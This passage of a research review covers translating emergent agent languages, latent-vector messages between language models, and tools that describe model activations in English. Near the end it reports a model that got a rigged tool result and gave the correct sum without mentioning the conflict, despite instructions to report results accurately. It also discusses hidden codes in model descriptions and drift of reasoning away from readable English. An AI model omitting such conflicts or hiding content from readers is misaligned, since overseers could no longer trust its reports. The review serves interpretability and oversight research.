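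Researchers have rarely, if ever, tested that directly. The closest experiment seems to be in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (Perkins, 2021), which used codes designed by hand to be easy for networks but hard for people. Online workers learned codes for coloured shapes and were then asked to write the messages for three combinations they hadn't seen. In one version, the codes used English abbreviations, so a red circle was "redcir" before any scrambling. For each type of code, the table shows the workers' accuracy and how long a network took to learn it relative to the plain code.

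| How the code changes the plain message | People's accuracy on new combinations | Network's learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | high | 1 |
| Word order depends on one attribute | 70% | 1.4 |
| Same reordering of letters in every message | 20% | 0.9 |
| Random numerical transformation | 4% | 1.9 |
| Each letter added to a running total | 2% | 4.6 |

The third code might turn "redcir" into "crreid" and "grntri" into "tgirrn". The network learned it as quickly as the plain code, but most people didn't see the pattern. The network's objects had five attributes instead of two, so the two columns aren't directly comparable, but the order of difficulty clearly differs between people and the network. The network also found even the running total much easier than a code with no structure, which took it more than 20 times as long to learn as the plain code. If a new network can learn a code,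 that is therefore only weak evidence that a person could.

Perkins also tested codes made from random two-letter words, which are more like an emergent language because their tokens mean nothing to a beginner. People did badly on new combinations with every code, including the plain one, even though there were only three colours and three shapes. Structure didn't help them, apparently because learning the words was already too hard. The participants were online workers playing a short game, and a linguist with notes, software and more time might do much better.

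## Can whole messages be turned into English without a bilingual dictionary?

A network could learn to translate whole messages into English sentences even if nobody works out what the individual tokens mean. But translation networks normally learn from huge numbers of paired sentences, and an emergent language comes with none. Only two networks use the language, the next training run will produce a different language, and people rarely play the agents' game unless a researcher pays them.

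Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, found an easier way to get translation pairs. They trained agents on a game with photographs, had the teacher describe 50,000 photographs that already had human captions, and paired each message with the caption of the same photograph. They then trained a translation network on these pairs.

The researchers wanted to rate emergent languages, not read them. They took 200 snapshots of agents in training and trained a network on each snapshot's messages before teaching it Romanian or Hebrew. The easier the messages were to translate into English captions, the more this earlier training helped, with correlations of 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. Topographic similarity, another way to rate the languages, had correlations of 0.03 and 0.003.

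Like other translation by co-occurrence, pairing by photograph can confuse features that often appear together. If the teacher uses a message to mean "dark", and most of the dark photographs show horses, the network will translate the message as "horse". The method also needs captions for the same photographs the teacher describes.

### Translating back and forth

Levy and colleagues did without pairs. They had a collection of messages and a collection of English captions, and their translation network never learned which caption belonged with which message. Training had three stages:

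1. The network learns English from a large body of text.
2. It continues training on the agents' messages, so that one network handles both languages and represents both with the same kind of vectors.
3. It alternates between two exercises, denoising and back-translation.

In denoising, the network gets a caption or message with some words shuffled, dropped or blanked out, and has to restore the original. This teaches it what a normal caption or message looks like.

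Back-translation creates training pairs from the network's own translations. Suppose the network translates the message "13 60 44 40 40 40" as "a table with a dog". The translation may be wrong, but the message is real, so the network can train on turning "a table with a dog" back into "13 60 44 40 40 40". It does the same in the other direction, translating a real caption into a draft message and then trying to recover the caption. Each direction produces training pairs for the other, and ideally both improve.

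### Four games with photographs

Levy and colleagues' agents played with a collection of about 117,000 photographs, each with five human captions. The teacher saw one photograph and sent six tokens from an alphabet of 64, and the student picked the photograph out of ten. The researchers varied how similar the nine distractors were to the target. If the target was a giraffe, they could be:

- random photographs, such as a fire hydrant
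- photographs from nine other categories, which might still share features with the target
- photographs from the same broad category, such as a cow
- other photographs of giraffes

The researchers ran each game five times and trained translators for three of the resulting languages. As controls, they applied the same method to messages from untrained agents and to about 30,000 Chinese captions. BLEU compares each translation with the photograph's human captions and takes the best match. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, provides the image-text similarity.

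| Source of the messages | Student's accuracy | Message entropy | BLEU | Image-text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors from other categories | 78% | 7.7 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Distractors from the same category | 71% | 6.8 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random distractors | 80% | 7.8 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Distractors from the same broad category | 77% | 9.3 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
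| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

Human captions have an image-text similarity of 0.29, so the best translations covered about 29% of the distance between the untrained control and human captions, and the worst about 18%.

Levy and colleagues expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate, but the results didn't follow that pattern. Telling giraffes from other giraffes was the hardest game, and its messages were the second easiest to translate. The researchers suspect that these agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size, which take few tokens to express. The game with distractors in the same broad category produced the most varied messages, which were the hardest to translate.

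### How good are these scores?

The Chinese control shows that the method is weak. Chinese captions can be translated into English, but the network turned one about two zebras strolling on the grassland into "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." So a low score may mean that the network translates poorly, even if the code can be translated. The agents' higher BLEU also doesn't mean that their code is easier to translate than Chinese, especially since the network had fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

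The untrained control is less informative than it looks, because its translator apparently produced strange text rather than ordinary captions of the wrong pictures. Levy and colleagues found that 57% to 70% of the word sequences in the trained agents' translations were absent from the training text, compared with 100% for the untrained agents. Strange text scores close to zero on BLEU whatever the picture shows, while a fluent caption of the wrong photograph would share phrases such as "a man on a" with the right one. To find out how much of the 9.21 comes from sounding like a caption, researchers would have to score the trained agents' translations against captions of other photographs.

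A test without a translator gives better evidence that the messages describe what is in the photographs. Levy and colleagues grouped photographs by message, using only photographs that showed a single kind of object. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one broad category, such as animals, and for 23%, more than nine in ten did. Guessing the category from the message alone gave an F1 score of 0.64 across twelve categories.

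The translators may have worked largely by memorizing a caption for each message. Between 93% and 99% of the messages in the test had already occurred in training. If the entropies in the table are in bits, as they appear to be, they correspond to only about 110 equally common messages in the game with the least variety and 620 in the game with the most. A network can memorize captions for a few hundred messages without finding any structure inside them.

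A phrase book would also explain a finding about compositionality. Translations were better for languages with higher adjusted mutual information, a measure that treats each message as an indivisible label, but worse for languages in which each token, or each position in the message, mainly carried one attribute. Levy and colleagues suggest that languages of the second kind convey more detail, which makes them harder to translate. Another possible explanation is that captions are formulaic, so the ideal code for this test has one message for tennis, another for trains and no finer distinctions. Only twelve languages were translated, so neither explanation is secure.

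The researchers also checked whether translators from different runs did well on the same photographs. The correlation was close to zero, so they concluded that every run creates its own code. This is some evidence against the idea that the translators scored points simply by producing typical captions, since typical photographs should then have scored well in every run. But even good translators should find some photographs easier than others, so a correlation near zero may also mean that scores for single sentences are mostly noise.

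### A mouse that wasn't there

The translator turned one message into "A table with a laptop and a mouse." The human caption mentioned a laptop and a second monitor, and Levy and colleagues say the photograph had no mouse. They think the translator had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. It would also have learned from English captions that a laptop often has a mouse beside it.

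Much of each translation must come from this kind of knowledge. The message "44 53 53 53 53 53" contains only two different tokens but was translated as "Two men are playing a video game together." That matched the human caption exactly, though Levy and colleagues chose their examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores. The invented mouse also came with an "and", so an "and" in the English isn't evidence that the message joined two concepts.

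BLEU penalizes such mistakes only lightly. Another message became "A man on a court with a tennis racket" when the caption had "A woman". Ignoring punctuation, that sentence scores 75, about eight times the average in the best game. A translation that dropped a "not" could score just as well. However, people writing captions describe what a photograph shows, and seldom write that it has no giraffe or that it shows either a cow or a horse. A translator trained on captions therefore sees few examples of "not" and "or", and a test based on captions can't show whether the messages express them.

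### Why a perfect round trip can be wrong

Back-translation can't correct a mistake like the one with the zebras if the network reverses it when translating back. If the swap is consistent, the original message still comes back unchanged, as in the systems Denamganaï studied.

Guerin, Steinert-Threlkeld and Chemla (2024), in *The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation*, produced this failure with invented languages. They made pairs of languages with the same grammar but different words, so that a perfect translation existed, and trained a network on 100,000 unpaired sentences in each language. Sentences translated into the other language and back scored above 70 on BLEU, but the one-way translations scored between 2.5 and 6.6. The network usually put nouns where nouns belonged and translated each word the same way every time, but it had learned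 the wrong translations.

The kinds of hints that real languages provide helped only a little. When the languages had 30% of their words in common, BLEU rose to 23, but nearly all the words the network got right were the shared ones. Giving the words realistic frequencies raised BLEU to 10, and sorting the vocabulary into ten topics that never mixed within a sentence raised it to 12. By contrast, adding 1,000 correctly paired sentences raised BLEU to 96, although using those pairs alone gave 31. Guerin and colleagues concluded that back-translation works on human languages because their speakers combine meanings in similar ways, not because of word order or word frequency.

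These numbers don't apply directly to agents, because the invented sentences made no sense and Levy and colleagues' network had already learned real English. But knowing English helps a network judge only which captions are plausible, and a caption about elephants in a green field is plausible even when it is wrong. Where captioned photographs exist, the obvious remedy is to add a thousand of Yao and colleagues' pairs to Levy and colleagues' unpaired messages.

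Methods for translating human languages are still improving, but slowly. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had several networks pool their translations and learn from the result. On chrF, a 100-point measure of overlapping letter sequences, this added 1.7 points when translating from English and 0.67 when translating into English. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022) uses a game between agents to improve translation between human languages. The shared task helps align the languages.

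### When is translation without pairs possible?

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out conditions under which unpaired text is enough. They had whales in mind, but their theory assumes very little about the source language. It starts from a set of candidate translators and a prior $\rho$, which gives the plausibility of any English text. The method chooses the candidate $\theta$ whose translations of the observed messages $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the most plausible overall:

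$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is candidate $\theta$'s translation of message $x_i$. The language model GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". A translator that confuses the two words will therefore produce many implausible sentences, and the method will reject it.

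The theory assumes that the candidates include a correct translator, that different messages always get different translations, and that the prior never rules out a correct translation. It also does not account for how long the search would take.

In one of their two models, every sentence states which animal eats which. If one Welsh word appears twice in the same sentence, and sharks are the only animals that eat their own kind, that word must mean "shark". The other animals can then be identified from what they eat and what eats them. With 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

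$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}+\frac{\log n}{\alpha d}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of animals in the English text, $r$ the number in the source language, $d$ the average number of facts per animal, and $\alpha$ how far the two sets of facts agree, from 0 to 1. Collecting more messages $m$ shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The second depends on how much there is to say about each animal, because two animals with the same place in the web can't be told apart.

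By this standard, translation is hopeless in the toy world of red and blue triangles and circles. Every colour appears with every shape, so a translator that swapped "red" and "blue" throughout would produce equally plausible English, however many messages it had.

Logical words pose a similar problem in Mu and Goodman's games, because the list of 312 concepts includes the opposite of each one. For example, the opposite of "red and triangle" is "not red or not triangle". If all the concepts are equally common, a translator that gave every message the opposite of its true meaning would produce the same collection of English phrases as a correct one. We could detect the error only from the form of the messages, for instance if a regular token for "not" made the negated messages longer. The agents' codes don't seem to have such a token.

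The other model assumes no structure in the source language, only that some statements are nonsense in both languages. The error is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)},$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators, $|T|$ the number of different texts in the source language, and $\alpha$ now the share of possible texts that are nonsense. A phrase book needs a separate entry for every message, so $\log|\Theta|$ grows at least as fast as $|T|$ and the limit never becomes useful. A code with rules needs far fewer entries than it has messages. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about agents that reuse a few hundred whole messages, and more about a code that says many things by combining a few parts.

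This seems to conflict with Levy and colleagues' finding that the most varied messages were the hardest to translate. But messages can be varied without having the complexity that the theory needs. If a teacher has five interchangeable messages for "giraffe", its code is more varied but expresses nothing more. Such a code also breaks the assumption that different messages have different translations.

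However, Levy and colleagues made the task easier than the one Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind. The captions described the same photograph collection that the agents used, so giraffes and tennis players were equally common in both. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that whales don't talk about smartphones, and agents working on a task that no human has described would present the same mismatch in subject matter.

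### Letting the student judge

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A test of translations therefore needs to catch those that are fluent but wrong.

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, proposed a test of translators that needs neither correct translations nor contact with the speakers. A program translates a conversation one turn at a time, and a language model judges whether the turns make more sense in their original order than shuffled. If the translations are invented, the judge should pick the original order no more than 50% of the time, because the translator makes up each turn without seeing the others. In trials with fifteen language models translating Wikipedia articles from little-used languages, the models' average scores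 correlated at 0.96 with ratings based on English versions of the articles. But the test needs a sequence of connected messages, so it can't be applied to Levy and colleagues' teacher, which sends one message per photograph.

Levy and colleagues suggest using the student instead. A program would translate a message into English and back, and the student would show whether the result still conveyed the details of the original. Nobody seems to have published this test yet. It would catch lost details, but it would miss two meanings that were swapped on the way into English and swapped back on the return.

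Starting from a caption written by a person would be a stricter test. If the network translated "two zebras" into the agents' message for elephants, the student would pick the wrong photograph. Andreas and colleagues tested translations from English in this way in 2017, but their method learned from people and agents in the same situations. Levy and colleagues' network translates captions into messages, with BLEU scores from 15 to 39 depending on the game. Those scores are weak evidence that a student would understand the messages. In the examples from the game with random distractors, the message for a skateboarder was "3 43 43 42 42 42" and the message for a person holding a phone was "3 58 43 42 42 42", so sending one instead of the other would score 54.

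The choice of distractors would matter as much as the direction of translation. In October 2026, Denamganaï tested English descriptions of the internal vectors of two language models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, readers who used the descriptions to identify which conversation a vector came from closed 58% to 74% of the gap between chance and a perfect score. A language model reading the descriptions closed only 12% of the gap when it had to choose between a true account of the conversation and fluent versions with one or two details changed. It closed at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

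A translated caption could fail in the same way. It might lead the student to a photograph of zebras when the alternatives are a bus and a pizza, but not when they are elephants. To test whether negation survives translation, an experimenter could translate "a tennis court with no players" and have the student choose between a photograph of an empty court and one of a court with players. If the translator dropped the "no", the student would choose the wrong photograph.

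## What does success or failure tell us about understanding agents' communication?

Mu and Goodman's results provide fairly good support for the claim that a student picks the right pictures after receiving a message that ACRe built. They only partly support the inference that the message carries the concept, and they hardly support the further inference that we understand the teacher's language.

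### From the right action to understanding

ACRe's messages helped the student, but when given a real message about a random concept, the student did no better than guessing. So the student needed the right message. This control matters even more in games where the student can do part of the task alone, because a message may then raise accuracy without conveying any information.

A correct action is weaker evidence that the message conveyed the concept, because a student can ignore the shape in "green and triangle" and still get most of the pictures right. A message can also "carry" a concept in two senses. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, recount a distinction that Lowe and colleagues made in 2019. A sender signals if its message depends on what it has seen, and a receiver listens if its behaviour depends on the message. Lowe and colleagues found that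 popular measures could detect signalling even when the receiver wasn't listening. Adjusted mutual information has this weakness because it compares messages with concepts and ignores the student's behaviour. The student's accuracy measures listening, but only for the distinctions that the test pictures require.

A message may also convey something that isn't on the experimenters' list. Five tokens from an alphabet of fourteen can carry about 19 bits of information, but picking out one of 312 equally common concepts takes only 8.3 bits. Some of the remaining capacity may carry details of the particular pictures in the round, which tests based only on the formulas for the concepts can't detect.

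Even if a message carried exactly the right concept, we might not understand it, because ACRe's rules are as hard to read as the agents' code. A person could type in "green and triangle" and send the message ACRe produces without learning any of the agents' language. Even if the student understood the message, the person couldn't read a reply.

### What better evidence would look like

Some researchers call a language interpretable because they can see patterns in it. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, trained a speaker and a listener on six shapes in two colours, using an alphabet of six characters. The speaker ended up with these names:

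| Colour | T | Square | Diagonal cross | Upright cross | Vertical line | Horizontal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ee, eee | d | e | be | b | bb, bbb |
| Blue | aa, aaa | f | a | ca | c | cc, ccc |

Each red character has a blue counterpart, with a replacing e, f replacing d and c replacing b. This pattern is convincing because it holds for all six shapes. Bhardwaj also suggests that the name for the upright cross combines the names for the vertical line and the diagonal cross. This is much less convincing, since by the same logic the horizontal line, "bb", would combine two vertical lines.

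Testing a prediction would separate the two readings better than re-examining the table. If the colour pattern holds, a speaker trained without the blue cross should still call it "ca", and a listener trained without it should understand. Researchers can also edit a message and check whether the student's action changes as they would expect from their translation. Lipinski and colleagues did something close to this when they wrote their own messages about number sequences.

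Agents that learned a human vocabulary have largely passed such a test. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to use human-defined phrases while hunting prey on a map. The researchers inserted messages that placed the prey to the north, south, east or west, and compared the agents' moves with their moves without a message. The agents generally became more likely to move in the stated direction. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to go left without a message, a habit that could have been mistaken for understanding if the researchers hadn't made the comparison.

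Predictions and edits still start from a translation someone already has in mind. A method that finds content nobody had thought to look for would be more impressive, if someone could then confirm that content in another way.

### When a translation fails

ACRe's failures may come from ACRe itself or from irregularities in the teacher's code. Either way, the messages aren't meaningless, because the student understands the teacher's real messages much better than the ones ACRe produces. Researchers can also test whether messages have content without translating them, by giving the receiver a message meant for a different case.

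This test is especially useful for the vectors that some language models now exchange. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, the sender sends the vectors from its last layer. A small trained network rescales them, and they enter the receiver's input between two marker tokens, where words would normally go.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues swapped such messages in three tasks in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026). Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and revise it repeatedly. The sender compressed its unfinished work into four vectors of 128 numbers, and the receiver used them while working on its own answer. In the first task, the two agents held different links in a chain of facts. In the second, one agent knew which of ten codes they needed and the other had the table of codes, so each had to send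 messages to the other. In the third, the agents answered science questions with eight possible answers, and each agent had one of the two facts needed.

| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Table of codes | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

On the science questions, the receiver did much worse with another example's message than with no message. This suggests that the vectors did more than put the receiver in a helpful state, because otherwise another example's message should have worked about as well as the right one.

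The researchers also changed a fact on the sender's side without changing anything on the receiver's side. The receiver switched to the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9% of cases in the first task and 100% in the second. So the vectors conveyed the fact, even though nobody had translated them into words. Gazzaev and colleagues don't claim that this is a readable or emergent language. They trained the channel separately for each task, with labelled examples that encouraged it to keep the relevant facts.

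Even if swapping messages makes no difference, the receiver may still be able to read the message but not need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) showed this in systems where one language model gives another its cache, the internal numbers it has stored for each token it has read. The first test used made-up facts that only the sender could see. Each example paired four invented names with four invented code words, and the receiver had to identify which name went with a particular code word.

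With the right cache, the model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing irrelevant pairs, it scored 23% to 25%, no better than guessing. With the cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched the correct answer for that other example. The model was clearly using the cache, even when doing so led to mistakes.

On ordinary benchmarks of school maths and science, which the receiver could attempt alone, using the right cache had too small an effect to matter. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues established that the effect was under 2.8 points, the average gain the system's designers had reported. A simpler test, replacing the cache with zeros, can mislead by making the receiver seem to rely on the sender's thoughts. On medical questions, this lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but giving it the cache for a different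 question lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but which one it got made little difference.

An overall effect near zero can be equally misleading, because it can hide effects that offset each other. In Zhang and Emu's tests on school maths, adding messages lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by 1 point. Messages from other problems lowered it by 6.17 points, so the right content must have recovered 5.17. Even the right message did no better than one the receiver had generated for itself, so the useful content didn't have to come from another agent. For the larger Qwen3-8B, both effects were reversed. The tests used 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one, so the exact figures are uncertain.

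Swapping messages can show that the receiver uses the sender's facts, but it doesn't show how the vectors represent those facts or what else they contain. Finding that out still requires interpreting the vectors.

### Putting vectors into words

The most ambitious attempt to read language models' hidden vectors is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA translates vectors from inside one model, not messages between agents. But some agents communicate by sending each other their hidden vectors, and a similar method could in principle translate those messages, though it would need training on the vectors they exchange.

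An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One takes a vector and writes a description of it in English, and the other reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Both first practise on summaries of the text that the model was processing. Then they train together, and the describer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt vector $\hat h$ comes to the original $h$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

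$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average vector. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries.

The reward doesn't require the English to keep its normal meaning, so in theory the two parts could develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which makes a code hidden in word choice or order unlikely. The test is weaker evidence against a code that swaps two meanings, because the swap might survive translation into French.

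The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether this changed the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt vectors from the old and new descriptions and added the difference between them to the model's own vector. When the added change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

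The edit may have just made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token. After this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push of the same kind, even though the edit didn't mention any number.

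NLAs have also helped researchers find something that nobody had listed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The training data confirmed a hypothesis that came from reading vectors, and that is much stronger evidence than a plausible description.

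### How accurate are the descriptions?

A useful description can still be mostly wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. In one test, a separate language model read only the description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. In another, it had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. A judge with access to the original text then checked each claim in the description.

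| Model under study | Questions about the text | Correct continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong. Knowing the topic would be enough to pick the right continuation from ten if the other nine were about football or tax law, and ACRe's test has the same weakness.

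Better reconstruction didn't reduce false or unsupported claims. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who studied other models, expected the rate of false claims to fall, but it stayed roughly flat. The descriptions did become more informative in that they better distinguished closely related texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice.

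Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points rebuilt vectors about equally well, although some of their descriptions were much less plausible than others. This result is a practical counterpart to Denamganaï's proof that a reconstruction can be perfect even when the description is misleading.

However, a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the vector. For example, when the model is planning a rhyme, the planned word isn't in the text yet. For this reason, the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false. An implausible description, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, is probably wrong about what the model is computing, but nobody can check directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025)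 also questions whether such descriptions represent what the model under study knows, because the describer is a language model too and may fill gaps from its own knowledge.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two patterns that help separate good claims from bad. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Newer methods also produce fewer made-up claims. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to favour descriptions that rule out more possible vectors, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first turn a vector back into text and then have a separate model answer questions about that text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail, than the best earlier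 method.

### Predicting what a model will do next

If we understood a model's vectors, reading them should help us predict what it would do in a new situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with surprising behaviour that arose in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

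They collected many such experiments and asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. A change counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 points or less. In some tests the predictor had only the transcript. In others, it could also use an NLA or one of two other tools for reading vectors.

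None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied, and the result was the same with predictors from two other companies. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but they hurt about as much as they helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the feature caused the behaviour. For changes that affected the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

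The descriptions may still be useful. The predictor could already read the whole transcript, which contained much of what the tools revealed. Someone who intercepts a vector message has no transcript, so they could learn much more from a description of the vector. In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools helped investigators discover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But Karvonen and colleagues' result gives us reason not to assume that a readable description explains why a model acts as it does.

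Reconstructing the vector more accurately may not solve this either. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that better reconstructions of a model's vectors didn't necessarily reproduce its behaviour better. Token overlap was a similarly poor guide to how well the student understood ACRe's messages.

### Does starting from human language help?

Language models' messages will probably be easier to translate than those of Mu and Goodman's agents, because language models learn from billions of human sentences, while the agents started with meaningless numbered tokens. An NLA's describer can already write English and starts as a copy of the model whose vectors it describes. No such interpreter exists for a small network that has invented its own code.

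Even the new words that language models invent often have recognisable parts. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that process both text and images play signalling games with photographs, drawings and flags. They asked the models, without further training, to invent a concise language for the pictures. The invented words included "Snowswoop" and "tribar".

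Fifteen people then tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's messages, with ten flags to choose from and no explanation of the new words. They were right 85% of the time with ordinary descriptions of up to five words and 43% with a single word in the invented language. GPT-4o scored 97% and 71% on the same task. Part of the drop was due to length. In another test, GPT-4o's accuracy with ordinary descriptions of flags fell from 94% to 78% when the limit went from five words to one. People's 43% was still far better than the 10% expected from guessing, and they could only have guessed if the messages had been in an unfamiliar code of numbered tokens.

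When agents write in human languages, researchers can also search for patterns they hadn't specified in advance, without decoding the messages first. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automated search through the messages of negotiating agents. The results suggested, for example, that as training went on, the agents offered more explicit exchanges of favours and wrote more often in languages such as French and Italian. These are hypotheses that people still need to test.

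The opposing view is that training can change what familiar words mean. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the text in which a language model reasons before it answers, but their argument also applies to messages. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the text before it close to ordinary English, just as nothing in the signalling game makes a token mean "red". Training a model to imitate written examples, by contrast, limits how far it can drift from them.

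They trained each of three small models on school maths five times by reward and five times by imitation. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed parts of it to other language models, which had to guess the final answer without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, training by reward produced less readable reasoning than training by imitation. Reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at following each other's reasoning than imitation-trained runs were. This resembles Levy and colleagues' finding that each run of a game produces its own code. The third model, Qwen, showed no such drift, apparently because it could already do much of the task and mainly had to learn to stop after answering.

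These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the readers were small too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far large models drift. Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't prove that better models must become unreadable, because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. By that measure, a model that reasoned in perfect English and always answered correctly would have drifted infinitely far from people, who sometimes make mistakes.

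Some drift is easy to translate. Sullivan and Koller give an example of Claude's style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Other text from large models is unreadable but may still be useful. They cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance.

Readable text can also leave out important information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Its vectors suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing its computation supported this. The model's answer was correct and clearly written,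 but a reader would have wrongly concluded that the tool had returned 491.

Pre-training on human language probably makes the gist of a message easier to recover but mistakes about the details harder to notice. Nobody is likely to think they understand "d e e e e" without help. But in one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Each word was ordinary English, and a reader would have to check the arithmetic to discover that the phrase was being used with a different meaning.
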